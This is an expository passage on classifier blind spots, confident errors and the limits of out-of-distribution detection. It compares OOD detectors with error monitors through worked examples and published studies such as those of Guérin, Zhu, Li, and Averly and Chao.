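### Blind spots that a shift creates

A classifier can fail on a group because of a mismatch between its training and its use. Lakkaraju and colleagues trace confident errors to such mismatches, which can come from biased data collection, changes over time or between places, or a subtle change in the task. The classifier that never trained on white dogs learned a colour rule only because nothing in its data contradicted the rule.

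A developer can check whether missing data caused a blind spot by adding examples of the affected group to the training set and retraining. If the errors largely disappear, missing data was probably the cause. If they persist, the cause may be something else, such as wrong labels or features that don't distinguish the classes.

A shift can also create a blind spot after training. Suppose a classifier has learned to predict icy roads from temperatures in Fahrenheit, and an updated sensor starts sending Celsius. A reading of 30 used to mean frost and now means a hot day, but the classifier still predicts ice. Hodge and colleagues list software that confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit as a cause of covariate shift, but this example doesn't fit their formula, because the right label for the same input has changed. Readings of 30 were common in training, so no detector that examines one reading at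 a time could flag the problem.

### Blind spots that a shift only exposes

Other blind spots exist without any shift. In Plumb and colleagues' SpotCheck experiments, for example, wrong labels rather than missing data caused the blind spots. When the affected group is rare, its errors hardly change the overall performance figures and become noticeable only when the group becomes more common.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 40% of the inputs in one group and 2% of all others. The overall error rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by the group's share:

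| Group's share | Errors in the group, per 10,000 inputs | Errors elsewhere | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 198 | 2.38% |
| 20% | 800 | 160 | 9.6% |

The overall error rate quadruples, although the classifier is as accurate on each kind of input as before. A manager who sees only the overall rate might think the classifier has deteriorated. In a random sample of errors, about one in six would come from the group when its share is 1%, compared with about five in six when its share is 20%.

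The group is a blind spot at both shares by Plumb and colleagues' definition, because its error rate is always 38 points higher than the rate elsewhere.

How common a group is in use affects only the classifier's average error rate, but changing how common it is in the training data can change what the classifier learns. If white dogs become more common in use, a classifier with the colour rule makes more mistakes. If developers add more white dogs to the training data, the next classifier may not learn the rule.

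A low error rate in testing puts some limit on the damage that a shift can do. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses a quantity called the weight ratio, which compares how likely an event is in training and in use, and takes the worst case over all events E with a probability of at least ε in use:

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \inf_{E:\; P'(E) \ge \epsilon} \frac{P(E)}{P'(E)}$$

When the group grows from 1% to 20%, the ratio is 0.01/0.20 = 0.05 for any ε up to 0.20, so an event within the group can become at most 20 times as common. Suppose a developer knows these shares and the overall error rate of 2.38%, but not the error rate within the group. In the worst case, the classifier gets every input in the group wrong, and the error rate in use rises to about 21%.

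If the training distribution contains no white dogs, the ratio is 0, and even a perfect score on that distribution doesn't guarantee that the classifier will handle them correctly. According to the paper itself, its guarantee fails in most of the practical cases people care about, since a classifier in use may receive inputs that never occurred in training.

These calculations require someone to know the group exists. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examines groups that the labels in medical datasets don't record. One of its cases is the chest-drain problem described earlier. A network for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUROC of 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without, where 0.5 is chance.

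If the X-rays of healthy lungs stay the same, the overall AUROC is the average of the two figures, weighted by each group's share of the patients with collapsed lungs. It would be about 0.91 in a hospital where 80% of those patients have drains and 0.80 in one where 20% do. Among patients not yet treated, none of whom would have a drain, it would be 0.77. The network would be the same throughout, and an OOD detector wouldn't necessarily flag the X-rays without drains.

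Even good records may not reveal such a change. Among their chest X-rays, Bissoto and colleagues found two clusters with similar records but a 6-point gap in accuracy. If 30% of a hospital's patients moved from the better cluster to the worse one, overall accuracy would fall by 1.8 points with little change in the records. This is weaker evidence than the chest drain example, because the clusters depended partly on the network's predictions. A radiologist can see a drain on the X-ray and count how many patients have one.

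## Confident errors compared with out-of-distribution inputs

The network that missed collapsed lungs in patients without chest drains failed on X-rays that an OOD detector might have accepted. Predictions fall into eight groups, depending on whether the input comes from the training distribution, whether the predicted label is right, and whether the confidence is above the threshold. Whether an OOD detector catches an error depends on which of these groups the prediction is in.

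### Eight kinds of prediction

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier was trained on 10,000 daylight photographs, ten of which show white dogs, and its confidence threshold is 0.65. Researchers define OOD inputs differently, so here a photograph is OOD if it shows a new class or comes from a night-vision camera.

| Distribution | Prediction | Confidence | Example | Confident error? | OOD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
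| In | Right | High | Black dog, "dog" at 0.98 | No | No |
| In | Right | Low | White cat behind a cushion, "cat" at 0.58 | No | No |
| In | Wrong | High | White dog, "cat" at 0.97 | Yes | No |
| In | Wrong | Low | Brown cat in deep shade, "dog" at 0.55 | No | No |
| Out | Right | High | Black dog on night vision, "dog" at 0.91 | No | Yes |
| Out | Right | Low | White cat on night vision, "cat" at 0.60 | No | Yes |
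| Out | Wrong | High | Green frog, "cat" at 0.99 | Yes | Yes |
| Out | Wrong | Low | Brown frog, "cat" at 0.55 | No | Yes |

Confident errors fill two of the eight cells and OOD inputs fill four. Only the green frog is both.

Combining a perfect OOD detector with the confidence threshold would stop every error in the table except the white dog. It would also reject three correct predictions: the cat behind the cushion and both night-vision photographs. Adding white dogs to the training data doesn't guarantee that the white dog's cell will be empty. In the SpotCheck experiments, the training set contained many pictures from each blind spot, but they had the wrong labels.

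A frog can never appear in the two cells for correct predictions on OOD inputs, because the classifier can only answer "cat" or "dog". *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) builds this into its definition. It describes OOD detection as finding inputs for which no predicted label could match the true one, and writes the probability that an input x is OOD as

$$P(y \notin \mathcal{Y}_{in} \mid x)$$

where 𝒴_in is the set of training labels. By this criterion, those two cells are empty and the night-vision photographs move to the in-distribution half of the table. Every OOD input then produces an error, but plenty of errors, including the white dog, still come from in-distribution inputs.

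### Model scope

People who install an OOD detector often want it to stop wrong predictions. In 2022, Guérin and colleagues argued that researchers should therefore test detectors on that goal directly. They study runtime monitors, which are programs that check a classifier's inputs while it is in use and reject those that seem unsafe. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for an input x, Ω(x) the true label and 𝒳 the set of all possible inputs. The model scope is the set of inputs that the classifier labels correctly:

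$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect error monitor accepts an input (0) if it is inside the scope and rejects it (1) otherwise. A perfect OOD detector applies the same rule to the in-distribution set 𝒟_ID:

$$m_f^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{D}_f \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad m^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{D}_{ID} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

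Only the error monitor depends on f. The white dog can therefore be outside one network's scope and inside another's, while a perfect OOD detector gives the same result for both networks.

Neither formula includes confidence. A perfect error monitor would reject both frogs, although the classifier is confident about only one, and would accept the cat behind the cushion. Confident errors are therefore only some of the inputs outside a model's scope.

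### Errors that a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues tested how well OOD detection works as a substitute for error detection. They used three collections of familiar images, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and paired each with nine OOD datasets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained images altered to cause errors. They tested all 27 pairings with two network architectures, a DenseNet and a ResNet, for a total of 54 scenarios.

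Since they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. They measured its recall (the share of the network's errors that it rejected) and its precision (the share of its rejections that were errors). With new classes, its precision was always 1, because no label the network could give was right. But its median recall across the 18 new-class scenarios was below 0.93, so in most of them the detector accepted more than 7% of the errors. On the altered images, recall was lower still, and precision also fell because the networks labelled many of them correctly.

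With new classes, all the errors that got through were mistakes on familiar images, so the recall depends on how common new classes are in the test. If they make up a share n of the inputs and the network mislabels a share e of the rest, a perfect OOD detector has

$$\text{recall} = \frac{n}{n + (1-n)\,e}$$

With n = 0.5 and e = 0.075, the recall is 0.93. If only 1% of the inputs come from new classes, it drops to about 0.12 with the same detector and network. A recall of 0.93 may therefore be far too high an estimate for a system that rarely receives inputs from new classes. However, the calculation includes errors at every confidence level, and a confidence threshold would catch some of those that the OOD detector misses.

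The researchers also compared six real monitors. The rankings differed between finding OOD inputs and finding errors. For example, a monitor called Outside-the-Box, which rejects inputs whose internal features fall outside the range of the training data, clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD inputs. For the other five monitors, the researchers chose the rejection threshold that gave the best score, so a developer without labelled test data might do worse.

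The data a monitor should learn from also depends on whether its goal is to detect OOD inputs or the model's errors. One ResNet mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images. These images are in-distribution, so an OOD detector should learn to accept them, but they lie outside the model's scope. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out while fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, its average recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, and its precision stayed at about 0.68.

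### A ranking that depends on misclassified images

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows that misclassified images can reverse a comparison between two detectors. The first is the ordinary confidence score, called maximum softmax probability (MSP). The second, GradNorm, calculates its score from the network's gradients, which describe how a measure of error would change if the network's weights changed. Zhu and colleagues applied both to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and averaged the results over four collections of new classes.

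They compared the detectors by FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted at a threshold that admits 95% of in-distribution images. MSP was 27.54% worse than GradNorm when every validation image counted as in-distribution, but 16.55% better when only correctly classified images counted.

Suppose, for example, that a network labels 800 of 1,000 familiar images correctly and 200 wrongly, and most of the errors have low confidence. To admit 95% of the 1,000 images, the threshold must be low enough to let in at least 150 of the errors, and many unfamiliar images of frogs will pass too. If only the 800 correct predictions count, 95% is 760 images, so the threshold can be higher. The usual test therefore penalises a score for being low on errors, even though a safety monitor should give errors low scores.

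Zhu and colleagues propose a different measure, the detection error rate, which counts both kinds of wrong decision:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\text{correct predictions rejected} + \text{wrong predictions accepted}}{\text{all predictions}}$$

One study tested nine detectors on 45 classifiers, using eight datasets of familiar, altered and new-class images. No detector consistently beat maximum softmax probability (MSP) by a wide margin. On VGG19, an older network, the researchers set each detector's threshold to accept 99% of the correctly classified training images. MSP then had an average error rate of 31.83%, compared with 33.70% for the detector ReAct and 68.34% for ViM. When the thresholds accepted 95%, ReAct's error rate was slightly lower than MSP's, at 21.19% compared with 21.84%.

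These results show that confidence was hard to beat in 2022, but between a fifth and a third of the decisions on VGG19 were still wrong. MSP also defines what counts as a confident error, so a threshold on it accepts every confident error. A monitor with a slightly higher total error rate could still catch more of them.

Detectors have changed since 2022, but different methods still seem to work best for detecting OOD inputs and for finding a classifier's failures. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites recent studies in which techniques tuned for OOD detection generally did worse at finding failures.

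### What uncertainty and feature distance measure

Guérin and colleagues questioned whether OOD detection was the right goal. In 2025, Li and colleagues argued that the usual detectors are also poorly suited to that goal. Some measure how unsure the classifier is about which of its labels to choose, and others measure how far the classifier's internal features for an input are from those for the training data. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

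In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) was 95% accurate on those classes. The experiment then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could detect images of dogs. This distance measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class centre, adjusted for how much each feature usually varies. The AUROC was only 0.537, which means the detector ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image about 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

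Dogs share most of the features that distinguish a cat from an airplane or a truck. Training did not require the network to learn how cats differ from dogs, so its features for the two animals overlapped almost entirely. All the dogs were OOD and outside the model's scope, but measuring their distance from the training data hardly helped to detect this.

To test how well features can distinguish familiar images from OOD ones, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both. They call it an oracle because a real detector wouldn't have the OOD examples. Even the oracle couldn't fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from other classes. With features from the largest network they tested, a vision transformer trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than 0.05 short of a perfect score. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible,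 but the limit applies only to linear detectors. A more flexible detector might find differences that the oracle missed.

Detectors also lose accuracy because they use too many features. Choosing the combinations of features that best revealed a particular OOD dataset raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 percentage points on average. But a choice that helped with one dataset made others harder to detect, so developers can't make the right choice without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

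Detectors based on uncertainty can fail in two ways. First, networks are often unsure about in-distribution images that show more than one kind of object and so have several correct labels. Many ImageNet photographs are like this, and the AUROC for distinguishing them from ImageNet-OOD images was only about 0.6. Second, networks can be confident about OOD images. They were as confident about textures from a "striped" category as about familiar images, so detection was close to chance. These textures therefore belong in the same cell as the green frog.

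A test on language is harder to interpret. BART, a language model, was trained to label pairs of sentences as "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Uncertainty thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted more than 95% of pairs from another dataset, SNLI. Li and colleagues count these as failures of OOD detection. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so any pairs that BART labelled correctly were within its scope, and an error monitor should have accepted them.

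### Remedies that Li and colleagues tested

Li and colleagues also tried several remedies. One of them, outlier exposure, adds outside examples to training, like the Latin letters in the digit experiment described earlier. It improved detection on most of the new-class tests but reduced accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%.

Another remedy is to add an "other" class. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It handled new classes such as bottles and cans well, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

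Developers can instead use a model that estimates how common each kind of input is in training. Li and colleagues object that this density isn't enough, because the odds that an input is OOD also depend on how common it is in the other distribution:

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})} \cdot \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

They illustrate this with two bell curves, both with a standard deviation of 1. The training data have a mean of 0 and the OOD data a mean of 2. A density rule would flag a value of −3 because it is very rare in training, even though it is about 3,000 times rarer in the OOD data. The rule would accept a value of 1.5, which is fairly common in training but 2.7 times as common in the OOD data.

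Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop methods to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. But any such estimate requires assumptions about what the other distribution contains, and a developer who has never considered frogs has no basis for choosing those assumptions.

### In defence of OOD detection

The formula for model scope can't be applied to a new input because it requires the true label. *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) defines an error variable that is 1 when a prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right, and points out that this variable can't be observed for an unlabelled input. A program can always calculate an input's distance from the training data, but that distance is only a proxy for whether the input is OOD, just as confidence is only a proxy for whether the predicted label is right. To be certain that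 a photograph shows a new class, someone has to find out what it shows.

A better argument for OOD detection is that developers are unlikely to have enough errors to train a separate error detector, since a good classifier makes few, as Granese and colleagues note. The ResNet with 127 errors in 50,000 training images is an example. The probe in the VGGT study described earlier found many confident failures, but it had to learn from examples of failures.

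Some error detectors don't need such examples. DOCTOR uses only the classifier's scores p₁ to p_K. It adds up their squares and rejects the prediction if the resulting ratio exceeds a chosen limit γ:

$$g(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2, \qquad \text{reject if } \frac{1-g(x)}{g(x)} > \gamma$$

For the brown frog, with scores of 0.55 and 0.45, the ratio is 0.98. For the white dog it is 0.06, and for the correctly labelled black dog it is 0.04. A limit of 0.5 would therefore reject the brown frog but accept the white dog. With only two classes, this rule ranks predictions exactly as confidence does, so it is least useful for the most confident errors. Granese and colleagues' mathematical guarantee also weakens as the classifier's scores depart from the true probabilities, as they do when a classifier is overconfident.

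A system should reject an input from a new class, such as a frog, whatever the classifier outputs. An error monitor should reject it too, so this alone doesn't make OOD detection the better goal. But it helps to know why the system rejected an input, because frogs and misclassified white dogs need different remedies.

A hospital may also have reason to reject correct predictions, such as those on scans from a new machine that the classifier hasn't been tested on. Yang and colleagues' broader definition of OOD inputs covers these scans, whereas a perfect error monitor would accept any that the classifier labels correctly.

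### Defining OOD by the deployed model

It is unclear whether a detector should reject altured images of familiar classes, because there are rival criteria for OOD inputs. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proposes that detectors reject only images of new classes, but existing detectors have difficulty doing this. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detectors and found that none could reject most new-class images without also rejecting many altered images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

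Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose deciding case by case, according to what the deployed classifier f gets right. Each test input x with true label y receives a mark z:

$$z = \begin{cases} +1 \ (\text{accept}) & \text{if } f(x) = y \\ -1 \ (\text{reject}) & \text{if } f(x) \neq y \end{cases}$$

To show why a detector should neither accept nor reject all altered images, they compared a standard ResNet-50 with one from CLIP, a system that had learned from a much more varied collection of images. For each network, they set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet images:

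| Test images | Standard network: correct | Standard network: accepted | CLIP network: correct | CLIP network: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer photographs (ImageNetV2) | 72.4% | 93.9% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| Art and cartoons (ImageNet-R) | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| Deliberately difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

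If the standard network labelled all the art and cartoons, it would be wrong on 63.8% of them. Rejecting them all would discard the 36.2% that it labels correctly. A test that rewards rejection would also score the standard network higher than CLIP's, because the standard network accepts fewer of these images, even though CLIP's network labels far more of them correctly.

The difficult photographs were chosen because a classifier had mislabelled them with high confidence. The standard network got essentially all of them wrong, yet 81.5% passed the confidence threshold. Because the images were selected this way, this figure doesn't show how common such errors are in ordinary use.

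Averly and Chao found that confidence was generally the best of five scores for finding errors on familiar and altered images, but that no score was clearly best for new classes. Using a single "reject" label therefore didn't produce a detector that was best in every case. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) comments that their approach reveals the problems of existing methods without solving them, but Averly and Chao had deliberately proposed no new detector.

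Their definition gives a clear answer for anyone whose only aim is to stop wrong predictions. A night-vision photograph should pass if the classifier labels it correctly, however unusual it looks. But z is −1 exactly when Guérin and colleagues' perfect error monitor outputs 1, so the definition renames inputs outside the model scope. Zhu and colleagues similarly define "in-distribution" by the training images that the model labels correctly.

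Using "OOD" in this sense is confusing. The white dog would be OOD even if the training data contained a thousand white dogs, and retraining could make it in-distribution without any change in the data. "In-distribution error" would become a contradiction, although it describes the errors that a conventional OOD detector misses. Developers looking for new classes, or for scans from an untested machine, would need another term for inputs unlike the training data. "Outside the model scope" describes the same inputs as Averly and Chao's definition without the confusion.

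### Two scores instead of one

A more recent proposal is to keep both tasks and use a separate score for each. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept a prediction only if one score suggests that the input is in-distribution and another suggests that the label is right:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ if } \; s_{OOD}(x) \ge \tau_{OOD} \; \text{ and } \; s_{ID}(x) \ge \tau_{ID}$$

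They judge the combined decision by its F1 score, which balances precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of all in-distribution inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly. Suppose a system receives 900 photographs of cats and dogs and 100 of frogs. It accepts 850 photographs, of which 820 are correctly labelled, 20 are cats or dogs with the wrong label, and 10 are frogs. Precision is 820/850 = 0.96, recall is 820/900 = 0.91, and the F1 score is 0.94.

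One of their examples shows why the two tasks should be tested together. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and the other with CutMix, which pastes pieces of one image into another. CutMix made it easier to detect handwritten digits as OOD, but it made the network's confidence worse at separating correct from incorrect predictions on familiar images. The standard network was better when both tasks were evaluated together.

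Using two scores helped most when the OOD images were very different from the training data, and made little difference when they were similar. Part of the method's advantage is built in, because a developer can set either threshold so low that everything passes, so the best result with two scores can't be worse than the best result with one. The F1 score uses whichever pair of thresholds works best on the labelled test images, and a developer who doesn't know what OOD inputs to expect can't choose that pair in advance. The method would also still accept a white dog that scores high on both.

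### When a trained class counts as OOD

Some apparent failures of OOD detection come from mistakes in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, which means it rated the supposedly OOD documents as more familiar than the in-distribution ones about two-thirds of the time. The detector was right to treat the supposedly OOD documents as familiar, because they were memos, and both the network's training data and the detector's reference data included memos.

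Balachandran then retrained the network without memos, which made them a new class, and the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911. With the original network, it rose to 0.936 when memos were replaced with advertisements, which that network had never trained on.

Balachandran presents this as a complement to Li and colleagues' 2025 argument, which concerns a limit that remains even when the test is sound, whereas a developer can remove this fault by correcting the test. The fault doesn't seem common in standard tests. Balachandran's check for it flagged only one of 24 standard dataset pairs, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, and Balachandran attributes that result to the difficulty of the pair rather than to trained classes in the OOD set.

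The corrected tests support part of Li and colleagues' case. Across 19 settings, a linear reader that had labelled examples of the OOD class reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. The difference was especially large when the new class for a text classifier was messages from an online group about Mac hardware. The detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, close to chance, while the reader scored 0.88. The network's response to these messages did contain signs that they were unfamiliar, but finding those signs required labelled messages from the group.
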